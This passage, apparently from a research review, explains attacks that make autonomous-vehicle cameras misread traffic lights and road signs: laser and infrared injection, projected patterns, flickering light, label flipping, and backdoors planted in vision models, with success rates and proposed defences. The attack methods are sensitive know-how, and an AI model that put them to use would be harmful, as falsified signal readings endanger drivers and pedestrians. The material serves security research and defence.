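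### Real lasers and five cameras

Yan and colleagues next took real lasers, a working traffic light and five cameras to a rooftop. They passed the recorded images to Apollo and to a recognition model built for the Nexar challenge. They kept the cameras still and varied the traffic light's distance, position and direction to give 120 arrangements for each colour. The traffic light's lamps were half the normal diameter, so 15 metres in the test corresponds to about 30 metres on a road.

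| Camera | Red-to-green, Apollo | Red-to-green, Nexar model | Green-to-red, Apollo | Green-to-red, Nexar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test board with a sensor linked to Tesla | 31.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% | 99.2% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.5% | 14.8% | 17.2% | 64.0% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.4% | 1.2% | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| OPPO smartphone | 4.4% | 59.6% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| OpenMV camera board | 17.4% | 0% | 47.4% | 100% |

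The red-to-green attack succeeded about 20.5% of the time overall. Yan and colleagues give an overall rate of about 45% for green-to-red, although the rates in the table average nearly 54%. They also write that green-to-red was easier for every camera and system, but the table shows the opposite for the Xiaomi dashcam with Apollo and the OPPO phone with the Nexar model.

The attack's success rate depends on both the camera and the model that processes its images, so a single average means little. With the phone's images, the attack turned red to green in 4.4% of cases when Apollo processed them and in 59.6% when the Nexar model did.

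In their abstract, Yan and colleagues report rates of 30% for red-to-green and 86.25% for green-to-red, which are the averages for the first camera in their table. The evidence that Tesla used that camera's sensor consists of forum posts from 2017 and 2018. The researchers tested the sensor on a development board with a separate lens, not in a Tesla, so the rates do not measure how a Tesla would respond.

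Many of the failed attempts still made the detector miss the signal altogether. This happened in 33% to 48% of cases on average, depending on the system and the colour of the light. These misses became more common as the light moved further away, and false colours became rarer. The stripe was brightest on the right, where the beam came from. Lights on that side of the image often disappeared, while lights on the left often kept their true colour because the stripe was too faint.

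The simulation helped the researchers choose effective settings. In a small green-to-red comparison, its settings worked in 14 of 20 attempts, while those a volunteer chose by judgement worked in 6 of 20.

### A moving car and a laser at the roadside

In the first driving test, the laser was inside the car with the camera, which removed the problem of aiming. A researcher drove at 5 to 20 kilometres per hour towards a traffic light 30 metres ahead. In 23 of 27 trials, Apollo detected the wrong colour in consecutive frames, and in the most successful trials the error lasted more than a second.

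The attacker then moved to the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and aimed by hand. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. (Yan and colleagues print this as 89.8%, but the counts give 87.5%.) Keeping light on the lens was much easier than producing the intended colour:

| Test by Yan and colleagues | Red-to-green | Green-to-red |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images, simulated stripe | 45 of 248 (18%) | 86 of 250 (34%) |
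| Five real cameras, stationary | About 20.5% | About 45% |
| Moving car, roadside laser | 16 of 38 (42%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

In the last test, which is the closest to a real attack, the laser attack succeeded more often from red to green than from green to red. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred experiments. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the attack as stronger from green to red, which fits the overall rates in the first two tests but not in the last.

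Yan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They blame unsteady aiming for the lower overall success rate, but that should affect both colours. The roadside test also used a more powerful laser, so the two beams may have reached the camera at strengths that favoured one colour change over the other. Whatever the cause, the stationary results are weak evidence that red-to-green is the lesser risk.

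A person drove the vehicle in these tests and Apollo analysed the recorded video, so the false colours did not affect the braking. The researchers replayed their best results in a simulator, where the virtual car sometimes ran the red light or stopped abruptly. The trial counts also don't show how long each false colour lasted, which matters because Apollo compares each result with earlier frames.

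Liu and colleagues later tested a laser stripe at higher speeds, although they did not try to swap the colours of a traffic light. With a green stripe over a stop sign and its printed patch, a detector missed the sign in every frame at 10 kilometres per hour and in 84% of frames at 50. Some of this effect came from colour alone, because the green light destroyed much of the sign's red. Success fell with speed because the beam stayed on the camera less reliably, but this kind of attack can still work above 20 kilometres per hour.

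### Keeping the stripe in place

A roadside attacker can't see the camera's images and doesn't know when each frame begins. If the pulses aren't synchronised with the frames, the stripe drifts up or down the image and covers the traffic light only some of the time. Yan and colleagues therefore needed to know the camera's frame rate, and they doubt that one setting could work on every camera. They suggest that a slowly drifting stripe might still cover the light for a few seconds. As a defence, they propose exposing the rows in a random order, which would scatter the stripe across the image.

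Guo and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They lit a stop sign with a flickering LED, so the coloured stripes reached the camera by reflection, and drove past at about 10 kilometres per hour. The sign classifier's errors depended on how well the flicker matched the camera and the car's movement:

| Timing of the flicker | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
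|---|---|---|
| Computed stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Matched to the frame rate and the car's position | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Also matched to the start of each frame | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

These are averages for attacks computed with full knowledge of the classifier, except 89.5%, which is the lowest result from any run. In the last row, the main wrong label, "priority road", is the one the attackers chose. To synchronise with the start of each frame, they had to attach a sensor to the camera's power wire, which requires access to the car beforehand.

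Stripes of random colours almost never changed how the classifier read the stop sign, so the attackers had to compute a pattern of several stripes. For a traffic light, one plain stripe can be enough to change the reported state. This difference would make sense if the sign's shape and lettering help the classifier, while a traffic light's state depends mainly on colour.

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes these attacks to a design decision in the sensor. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), electromagnetic signals can also exploit a sensor by putting coloured strips into an image.

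### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures of different lengths into one image. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, such as a lit lamp, and long ones preserve detail in shadow. HDR works only if the lighting stays the same throughout the sequence of exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) use a pulsed flashlight to change the lighting during the sequence.

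A pulse is more likely to land in a long exposure than in a short one. Suppose the camera estimates a surface's brightness by averaging three exposures, after correcting for their lengths, and the true value is 10. If a pulse adds 60 to the estimate from the long exposure alone, the average becomes (10 + 10 + 70) ÷ 3, or 30. The camera then processes the scene as if it were three times as bright, and may darken the final image to compensate. The image can also go dark if the camera discards the overexposed frame and has only underexposed ones left.

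In indoor tests, the effect of pulsed light varied widely between cameras. Half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and 33.7% of a Wyze security camera's were at least 80% darker under pulsed light than under steady light of matched brightness, while several other cameras produced brighter images. Pulses also darkened 27% of frames by at least half in a camera that was not merging exposures, so merging does not explain every effect. In a separate simulation, the extreme darkening appeared only at night.

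Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source OpenPilot software, in a parked car with the flashlight 3 metres ahead. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, but a speed-limit sign became brighter. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but under attack it showed neither. These colours are graphics on a screen, not signal colours the camera misread.

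The study demonstrates a change in brightness and contrast, not in colour. Its brightness measure combines the three channels into one number:

Y′ = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.

A red lamp at RGB (230, 60, 40) and a green one at (40, 116, 45) both score about 95, so the measure could miss a complete change from red to green. The researchers did not measure hue or test any traffic lights. A white flash adds light to all three colour channels, so it seems more likely to wash out a red lamp than to turn it green.

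A darkened image could still indirectly lead to a wrong signal state, because Apollo's reviser reuses an earlier state when the current one is unclear. If the image went dark just as a signal changed from green to red, the car might briefly keep treating the signal as green, although nobody has shown this in a test with merged exposures.

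## Can light aimed at the signal or the sign mislead the car, even when people cannot see it?

An attacker who aims a laser at a car's camera has to track a small lens as the car moves. Traffic lights and road signs don't move, so an attacker who shines light on one has to aim only once, and every suitable camera that approaches records the result.

Some of these attacks change the colour a camera records. Others add a bright spot or a pattern, which may mislead a model mainly by hiding letters or creating new edges. Many experiments mix the two effects, and only a few show which one caused the error.

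### Lighting a lamp that is switched off

An older traffic light has an incandescent bulb behind each coloured lens. The bulb gives a yellowish light, and the lens lets through only the signal's colour. A reflector behind the bulb sends stray light forward so that drivers can see the lamp from further away.

In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) shone lasers into the lamps of a real incandescent traffic light. The beam passed through the lens, struck the reflector and scattered inside the housing. This made the lens glow, so the unlit lamp looked lit to a camera.

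The lens limits which colours the attacker can use. A green lamp's lens lets green and blue light through but blocks red, and a red lens blocks green, so a laser can't make the red lamp glow green. To make a red signal register as green, the attacker uses the laser to light the green lamp while the red one is still on. The camera image then shows two lit lamps, which the model must classify as a single state. The false light comes from the real green lamp, so its position doesn't reveal the attack.

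Near-infrared light passes through lenses of every colour, so an attacker can use it on any lamp.

### Why invisible light has a colour in the image

The false colour of near-infrared light depends on how much of it leaks through each of the sensor's colour filters, as Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain in *Invisible Reflections* (2024). Suppose a grey surface has the values (100, 100, 100) for red, green and blue, and infrared light adds 90, 30 and 80. The result is (190, 130, 180), a shade of magenta. A sensor whose red filter leaks much more than the other two would show the surface as reddish instead. Real sensors differ in this way. Zimmer and colleagues measured the largest effect in the red channel, while Sato and colleagues found it in the blue channel of a camera made for cars. The false colour also depends on the surrounding light. On the same camera, the infrared spots looked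 orange by day and purple at night.

Infrared produced false greens as well as false reds, although it doesn't look green in any of these tests. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues switched the signal off and shone infrared into the green lamp, Apollo classified the signal as green, and so did a network they had trained on the LISA images of American traffic lights. When they shone infrared into the middle or top lamp, both classified it as red. The most likely explanation is that the networks relied on the position of the glowing lamp. Position can expose a false colour in other attacks, but here it seems to have helped the attacker.

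### What three recognition models reported

The researchers tested Apollo, Autoware and the LISA-trained network in a dim room, with a camera made for cars 5 metres from the signal. With the signal switched on, they got these results:

| Model | Red light, green laser in the green lamp | Red light, infrared in the green lamp | Green light, red laser in the red lamp | Green light, infrared in the red lamp |
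|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Green | Green | Red | Green (attack failed) |
| Autoware | Red-right | Red (attack failed) | Red-right | Left-red-straight |
| LISA-trained network | Stop (attack failed) | Go | Stop | Stop |

Autoware never labelled a red light as plain green. Its error was to label it "red-right", which appears to mean a red light with a right-turn arrow, so the error might let a car turn but not drive straight on. The LISA-trained network resisted the green laser but not the infrared one. It also output "go" when infrared lit the yellow lamp below a lit red one, so the position of the lamp can't explain all of its errors.

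Bhupathiraju and colleagues also write that a green laser made all three models read red as green, whatever the beam's width. Their tables contradict this for Autoware and the LISA-trained network. The tables give one label for each combination, not an attack success rate, so they show that an error can happen but not how often.

A traffic signal that has lost power is easier to attack because no red lamp is lit alongside the false green. When the signal was off, a green laser aimed at the green lamp made all three models detect a green light.

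### The moving test and its limits

The only moving test took place indoors, with the camera travelling in a straight line from 20 metres to 5 metres away from the signal at about 2.6 kilometres per hour. It used infrared light and only the LISA-trained network. The network classified the red light as green in 86% of the frames and the green light as red in 100%.

At that speed, slower than a normal walk, the camera takes about 21 seconds to cover the 15 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers them in just over one second, and its camera shakes more. The test also used no driving software, so it doesn't show whether a car would have entered the junction.

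Daylight is another obstacle because the researchers expect the power they need to rise in proportion to the surrounding light. The room had an illuminance of 110 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface). Sato and colleagues measured 982 lux in a daytime test outdoors, which would require about nine times the power, and full sunlight is much brighter still.

The results may not carry over to LED signals either. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested only an incandescent signal. An LED signal uses an array of small light sources instead of a single bulb, so it may have no large reflector to scatter a beam across the lens. The attack might therefore have few targets in a city that has switched to LEDs. The researchers say incandescent signals remain widespread because replacing them is slow and expensive, but part of their support for this is a report from 2009.

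### Early infrared attacks and a false red light

In the first infrared experiments on car cameras, researchers tried only to blind them, and the results depended on the camera. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes two of these studies. Infrared LEDs blinded the camera for more than five seconds in one study but had no such effect in the other, because that camera's filter let through only a narrow band of wavelengths.

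Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, put infrared LEDs inside a small model of a traffic light and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a red traffic light and, at the highest power, also a stop line. People at the scene saw only an unlit model.

This attack creates a fake red light rather than changing the colour of a real one. It worked only up to about 10 metres, even at full power, and when the model traffic light hung too low, the car classified it as an obstacle. Wang and colleagues report no attack success rate, but their test showed that a production car could accept infrared light as a traffic signal and that it did not reject a traffic light for being much too small.

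As a defence, they propose checking nearby surfaces for the light's reflection. In their tests, a camera recorded visible magenta light reflected from a wall but not infrared light from the same position. Sato and colleagues point out that this check can't protect road signs, because signs don't normally produce their own light.

### An infrared spot on a road sign

Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser onto real aluminium stop signs and speed-limit signs. The camera recorded a coloured spot that people could not see. A program simulated spots of different sizes, strengths and positions, and searched for the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct sign. The attack is black-box because the search needs only the model's predicted labels and confidence scores. Any wrong label counts as success, so the attacker can't choose which one the model gives.

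Indoors, the computed spots fooled every model in the main test on every attempt. On the stop sign, spots in random positions never fooled three of the four models and fooled the fourth in 20% of attempts. The spot therefore had to cover the right part of the sign, not just add an odd colour to it. The speed-limit sign was easier to attack, and one detector failed on it wherever the spot landed.

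The stop sign's red background also made the attack harder. A purple or orange spot stands out less on red than on white, and success against the stop sign dropped sharply once the indoor lighting exceeded 230 lux. Spots computed for one small network always fooled two larger ones on the speed-limit sign, but never on the stop sign. A spot computed for the YOLOv3 detector at a distance of 6 metres failed completely at 4, 5 and 7 metres.

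For the driving tests, the researchers put the camera in a car and approached the signs at 5 to 13 kilometres per hour. With their main camera, the models misclassified the sign in 85% to 100% of frames at night and 80% to 100% by day. But the researchers doubt the attack would work in strong sunshine without a much more dangerous laser.

They also tested PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of an image in turn and certifies the model's answer as reliable if it stays the same. This makes sense for a photograph of a dog, which is still recognisable with a small square covered, but on a speed-limit sign the square may hide the digit that matters. On simulated attacks, PatchCleanser lowered the models' average accuracy from 29% to 4% and certified a wrong answer in 54% of cases.

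The researchers' own detector worked better. When laser light bounces off a rough surface, its waves interfere and form speckle, a fine grain of bright and dark points. The detector looks for this grain in areas with a suspicious colour. By day, it caught 96% of attacked signs and raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal ones. At night, it caught 92% and raised false alarms on 6.7%. These are early results, since each set had only 75 attacked and 75 normal images.

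### Choosing the false sign

The attack by Zimmer and colleagues lets the attacker choose how the car misreads a sign, for example by making it read a stop sign as a speed limit. It projects a pattern of small squares in infrared light without using a laser, so the speckle detector cannot detect it.

To compute the pattern, the researchers first modelled how infrared changes a sign's colours. For each colour channel,

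new value = old value + ρ × old red value.

The factor ρ (rho) is largest for the red channel and shrinks as the surrounding light gets brighter. Each channel gains ρ times the area's red value. Suppose ρ is 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue. A white area at (150, 150, 150) becomes (225, 180, 195), which is pink. A red area at (150, 30, 30) becomes (225, 60, 75), a brighter red. A blue area at (20, 60, 150) barely changes because its red value is low.

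The squares block the infrared light, so the sign's colours stay normal there and shift everywhere else. A search program moves squares at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to the chosen label. When the researchers lit a sign with infrared but left out the pattern, the model still classified it correctly, so the error came from the arrangement of shifted and unshifted areas.

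On stored images with very little surrounding light, the attack made the system classify German stop signs as a chosen speed limit in 76% of cases and American stop signs in 98%. Making it classify one speed limit as the highest available was easier and worked almost every time, probably because speed limit signs look similar.

The researchers then projected the patterns onto real signs at about 1,000 lux. Outdoors with a stationary camera, all ten patterns designed to turn a stop sign into a speed limit worked, and eight of the ten designed to raise a speed limit did. They also drove past the signs, starting from 30 metres away:

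| Intended error | Frames with that error at 10 km/h | Frames with that error at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Higher speed limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In one of these videos, all but one of the 163 frames received the same false label, so a check for sudden changes between frames would flag little.

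Ordinary defences helped only partly. On stored images, the attack made the model mislabel 95% of the German signs. Two kinds of smoothing, which blur small details, reduced this to 68% and 62%, and training the model on altered images reduced it to 63%.

Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector that rejects a sign if it has too many separate shapes, because the projected squares create many extra ones. With a stationary camera, the detector missed only about 2% of attacked images and accepted every normal one. With a moving camera, it missed 25% of attacked images. The researchers used the images from these experiments to set a separate limit for each case, 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving one. A real car would need a rule that works at every distance and on unfamiliar signs.

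### A spinning display in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues used a different infrared source, a small fan with LEDs along its blades. When it spins in front of a sign, people can see through it, but a camera may record a bright disc or segments of one. The attacker can change the shape by remote control or switch the lights off to let a particular car pass.

The camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts for at least one turn of the fan. If the fan turns 50 times per second, one turn takes 20 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond exposure would capture only a twentieth of the turn. Cameras use short exposures in bright daylight, so the attack works only in dim conditions, such as at dawn or at night.

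The results varied with distance and model. With a 30-centimetre display in front of a stop sign, one network (ResNet-50) was wrong in nearly every frame from 5 to 20 metres. Most of the others recognised the sign only at 5 metres, which may be too late for the car to stop. One general-purpose detector, Faster R-CNN, withstood the full disc at every distance.

The most common false label was "no vehicles", a sign that in Germany is an empty white disc with a red border. The display put a bright disc over the letters or numbers and left red around it, so the picture resembled the false sign. This looks more like an attack on shape than on colour.

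Tests with visible colours give clearer evidence about the effect of colour, because only the disc's colour changed. In front of a stop sign, blue, cyan and magenta discs caused an error in every frame at all four distances. Red, green and yellow discs caused no errors at 5 metres and had mixed results further away. Of these six colours, only the three that always worked contain blue light. A red stop sign has little blue of its own, which may be why the blue light was so disruptive. Infrared also appears magenta on the camera used in these tests, so this false colour may partly explain why the infrared display worked.

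In the driving test, a car in an indoor car park approached a speed-limit sign with a 15-centimetre display at up to 10 kilometres per hour. The researchers recorded five runs and tested seven networks on the video. The best network was wrong in 23% to 60% of frames, depending on the run, and one of the weakest was wrong in 74% to 98%.

An infrared-blocking filter on the camera stopped the attack completely. Kühr and colleagues also wrote a detector for cars without the filter. It looks for overexposed areas whose surroundings contain more strong red and blue than strong green, which is how this sensor shows infrared. It caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. A sensor that shows infrared differently would need a different rule.

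The driving tests on signs are all limited because the researchers recorded video from a car and had models classify it, so the false labels could not affect the car's braking.

### Visible projections

An ordinary projector gives the attacker much more control over colour than infrared does, but it can only add light, and how much of that light the sign reflects depends on its paint. Suppose red paint reflects 80% of red light and 5% of green, and white paint reflects 90% of both. If daylight supplies 200 units each of red and green light, the red paint reflects 160 units of red and 10 of green. Adding 200 units of green light from a projector raises the reflected green to only 20, so the paint still looks red. The same light doubles the green reflected by the white letters from 180 to 360, so the letters turn green. A projector can therefore recolour the white lettering on a stop sign much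 more easily than its red background.

The optical attack OPAD, described in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), can mislead a model with projected light. It starts with a pattern computed for a stored image and corrects it for the way light changes between the projector and the camera. According to the survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks* (2023), the correction covers the projector's uneven response and the camera's response to different colours. In one demonstration, a model classified a real metal stop sign as a speed limit 30 sign.

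SLAP, another projector attack, has also worked on a moving vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto a stop sign beside a private road and fooled two detectors with a success rate above 77%. Like OPAD, SLAP uses a computed pattern, so its success doesn't show that a plain change of colour would be enough to fool a detector. Projections fade in bright surroundings, and Sato and colleagues note that earlier such attacks worked only in certain lighting, such as at night.

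### What people would notice

The methods differ in what they leave for a driver or pedestrian to see:

| Method | What a person could notice | Main change in the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Visible laser in an unlit lamp | Two lamps lit at once | A false colour in a real lamp |
| Infrared laser in an unlit lamp | Usually nothing on the signal | A magenta glow in a real lamp |
| Infrared LEDs in a model traffic light | The model itself, apparently unlit | A false red light |
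| Infrared laser spot on a sign | Usually nothing on the sign | A coloured spot |
| Infrared pattern on a sign | Nothing on the sign | A pattern of shifted colours |
| Spinning infrared display | A fan in front of the sign | A bright disc or segments |
| Visible projection | Colours or shapes on the sign | A computed pattern |

Experts disagree about how noticeable visible projections are. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes them as hard to notice because they can appear and vanish in an instant. Zimmer and colleagues consider the light that projections need far from stealthy. Both may be right, since a driver could miss a flash lasting a fraction of a second, but a projection that has to mislead a car throughout its approach stays visible for several seconds.

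Some people can see infrared light that is invisible to most. When Wang and colleagues asked 100 men and 100 women what they could see, seven perceived light just beyond 780 nanometres, but nobody saw light further into the infrared. The laser attacks on traffic lights and signs mostly used light at about 780 nanometres, so a few people might notice a faint glow.

An attentive driver still sees the real red light or stop sign and can brake when the car doesn't, but would probably take the car's mistake for an ordinary fault.

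## Can a model be taught the wrong colour meanings during training?

The attacks described so far target models that learned the colours correctly. Data poisoning corrupts the training data or labels, so the model itself is faulty and may classify a red light as green even when the camera image is normal.

An attacker can teach a model the wrong colour meanings by swapping labels, so that images of red lights are labelled "green". The attacker can also insert a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger, such as a sticker, appears in the image. A third method keeps the images unedited and the labels correct, but adds a misleading cue to the scene. If a certain picture always appears beside a red light during training, the model may learn to rely on the picture instead of the light.

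### Swapping two labels

For two classes, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) writes a flipped label as 1 − y, where y is the true label. If 0 stands for red and 1 for green, the corrupted label is

y′ = 1 − y.

Red becomes green, as in the target mapping of the patch attacks, and green also becomes red.

Randomly relabelling a few red lights as "green" in the training data does little damage. Suppose an attacker relabels a share p of the red lights, and nothing in the images sets them apart from the rest. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives every red light a probability of about p of being green. If the attacker relabels 10% of them, the model gives red a probability of about 0.90, so it still reports red. It starts to report green only when the attacker relabels more than half.

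Swapping every red and green label in the training data can teach a model the wrong meanings, but testing will reveal the swap if the test labels are correct. On a correctly labelled test set of 45 red lights, 45 green and 10 yellow, a model that has learned the swap perfectly gets only the yellow lights right and scores 10%. However, developers often split one dataset into a training part and a test part. If the attacker corrupted the labels before the split, the test labels contain the same swap and the model scores 100%.

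In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues trained a model on a collection of German road signs after swapping the labels of two of the 43 classes, priority road and yield. The model classified 98.4% of the priority road signs as yield and 99.6% of the yield signs as priority road. Its overall accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.9%, which a developer would notice. On test data with the same two labels swapped, its accuracy was 95.8%.

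The researchers made this swap without editing a label. Software usually shrinks images before training, and the simplest method keeps only one pixel from each small block. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels can make a picture of one sign shrink into a picture of another. A person who checks the full-size image sees the right sign with the right label.

A swap in a rare class is harder to spot because overall accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the test set. If red left arrows make up 2% of the test images, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most two percentage points of accuracy.

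In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) tested the effect of wrong training labels on a model that identifies vehicles from sound recordings of traffic. Trucks made up 2.7% of the clips. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, the model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Overall accuracy was a poor check because a model that called every clip a car would have scored about 84%. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose the attack. Dahme reports relabelling 192 truck clips in one test, but the training set had only about 182, so the study's counts may not be fully reliable.

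### Backdoors on road signs

A backdoored model gives correct answers until the trigger appears. If x is an image of a red light, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and f is the model, the attacker wants

f(x) = red and f(T(x)) = green.

A test set without the trigger checks only the first condition, so even separate results for each class look normal.

An early backdoor attack used a sticky note on a road sign. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which reproduces the attack, reports that the backdoored network classified 85% of ordinary signs correctly. Adding the note reduced that accuracy by 99.2%.

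Reif and colleagues tested a backdoor triggered by a particular colour. They added a small yellow patch to 5% of the training images and labelled those images as 100 km/h speed limit signs. The model scored 97.08% on ordinary test images, almost the same as a model without the backdoor (97.14%). When the patch was present, it reported the false speed limit for 99.03% of images. On photographs of real signs, a yellow sticker also caused the error, but pink and green ones did not. A developer who tried a few stickers of other colours would therefore have found nothing wrong. The researchers give no success rate for the photographs.

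The trigger can also be a spot of light. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew laser spots on 5% of their training images of Chinese signs and labelled those images "stop and yield". They then photographed real signs with a phone while a colleague pointed a laser at them.

| Colour of the spot | Photographs classified as "stop and yield" | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
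| Red | 90.5% | 95.9% |
| Green | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Blue | 95.3% | 96.0% |

A model trained on clean data scored 96.8% on ordinary images and never classified a sign with a laser spot as "stop and yield", so the poisoned data caused the error. Colour was an important part of the trigger. The red and green spots had the same shape, but a model trained on red spots responded to only 5% of green ones, and a model trained on green spots responded to 2% of red ones. The researchers also trained one model to report "stop and yield" for a red spot and a speed limit for a green one. The red spot worked in 80.3% of photographs and the green spot in 84.9%.

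These tests used real lasers and signs but no vehicle. The researchers cropped each photograph around the sign, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car's detector would have found the sign or how long the false label would have lasted.

The best trigger colour may depend on the intended error. *Color Matters* (2026) reports tests on face images in which a mask made a model confuse black and blond hair. A white mask was better at making the model label black hair as blond (91.7% against 84.7% for a black mask), and a black mask was better at making it label blond hair as black (99.9% against 91.3%). By analogy, a green trigger might suit a red-to-green attack, but the study did not test traffic lights.

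### A colour shift as the trigger

A backdoor trigger doesn't have to be an object. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, use a small change in the colour of the whole image. They add the same three numbers to every pixel:

p′ = p + t.

Here p holds the pixel's red, green and blue values, and t is the shift. If t is (−10, 15, 5), a lamp pixel at (200, 60, 50) becomes (190, 75, 55), which is still clearly red. But a model with the backdoor could report green, because it has learned to respond to the shift across the whole picture.

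A backdoor is meant to respond to the same colour shift on every image, whereas the recolouring attacks on stored images search for a separate shift for each one. The researchers searched for a shift that a partly trained model learns easily and that keeps the picture looking natural. They poisoned at most 5% of the training data and tested the method on several image collections, including one of German road signs. They found the colour shift harder to remove by compression and similar processing than earlier triggers based on image style.

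Other studies use colour filters. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) explains that backdoors triggered by Instagram filters are harder to detect than those triggered by a small added shape, because a filter changes the entire image in a way that depends on what the image contains. *Kaleidoscope* reports a success rate above 84% for a filter trigger under real lighting, but its pictures were unrelated to traffic.

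On a road, an attacker could cause a colour shift by shining light into the camera, as with Yan and colleagues' red laser. A model with a matching backdoor might then make a mistake even though the laser would not have fooled it without the backdoor. A sunset or a white-balance error might also activate the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

### Backdoors made only from labels

A developer who owns all the training images might feel safe from backdoors, since nobody else can add a trigger to them. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, show that corrupt labels can be enough. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

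1. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contain the trigger, and records how its weights change.
2. A search program looks for false labels that would push the weights in nearly the same direction when a model trains on the untouched images.
3. The attacker changes the labels for which the search gives the strongest result.

The developer's training data doesn't contain the trigger, but training on it moves the model's weights towards those of the backdoored model. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers changed 1,000 of 50,000 labels (2%). The resulting model misclassified 99.4% of images with the trigger in the way the attacker wanted, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%.

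FLIP needs roughly a tenth as many false labels as the more obvious method of relabelling the images that most resemble the trigger. Its success rate depends on the trigger and the type of network. The 99.4% figure is for a faint wave pattern over the whole image. With a trigger of just three altered pixels, the same number of false labels gave a success rate of only 21.2%. On a network called VGG, the wave pattern worked in only 48.0% of cases.

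All of these tests used stored images of everyday objects. To use the wave pattern against a car, an attacker would have to make it appear in the camera's image, which FLIP does not address.

### Billboards that change with the lights

An attacker may not need access to the training dataset. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) placed electronic billboards beside traffic lights and let the car collect the misleading images itself. They ran the whole experiment in the CARLA driving simulator.

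The researchers first trained a network to classify lights as red, yellow or green in a simulated town with 24 traffic lights. It scored 99.57% there but only 65.51% in a second town with 37 lights. Its developers would therefore have good reason to retrain it in the second town. The scenario assumes that the people who label the new images are honest.

During retraining, each billboard showed a picture in step with the light beside it. After retraining, the attacker changed the pairing:

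| True state of the light | Picture during training | Picture during the attack | Answer from a model that follows only the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Cat | Fish | Yellow |
| Yellow | Fish | Dog | Green |
| Green | Dog | Cat | Red |

At a traffic light with a billboard, the picture on the billboard predicts the light's state as reliably as the lamp does. Training rewards correct answers regardless of which cue the model uses, and a billboard is much larger in the image than a lamp.

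When the researchers retrained the network on clean data, it scored 98.25% even on test images with billboards, so the pictures alone did not confuse it. Poisoned retraining had a large effect:

| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy under attack at the same lights | Accuracy under attack at all lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
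| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | Same set of lights |

The last column includes lights that had no billboard during training, so the false association spread to new junctions.

With all 37 lights poisoned, the network's accuracy was 33.89%, about what it would get by guessing among three equally common states. It could also get this score by following the lamp in about a third of the images and the billboard in the rest. If it followed only the billboards, it would score zero, because the attack pairs every picture with the wrong state.

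The sharp drop between 18 and 37 poisoned lights also makes sense. With 18 poisoned, the network still trained on 19 lights where it had to read the lamp. With all 37 poisoned, nothing in the training images showed that it should read the lamp rather than the billboard.

The attack still worked when the researchers moved the billboards by a few metres or used other pictures. It was weaker when they retrained only part of the network. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when they retrained about a fifth of the network's weights and 62.4% when they retrained all the weights.

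Patel and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not how often the model mistook red for green. The pairing they tested would push red towards yellow. In their general description of the attack, they suggest showing the dog at a red light, which would push red towards green, but their test data do not include that pairing.

A real car might also be less vulnerable than the simulated one. The simulated car's network appears to have received the whole camera image, including the billboard. In a two-step system such as Apollo, a billboard outside the detected box might never reach the recogniser. Real billboards would also have to stay synchronised with the signals while the developer collects data, and be readable from the road in glare and rain.

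Ordinary testing could easily miss this attack. If the developer collects test images during the same period, the billboards still agree with the lights and help the network score well. A better test would hide the billboards or use lights in another town, but the study does not report how the poisoned network performs without them.

### Finding poisoned data and labels

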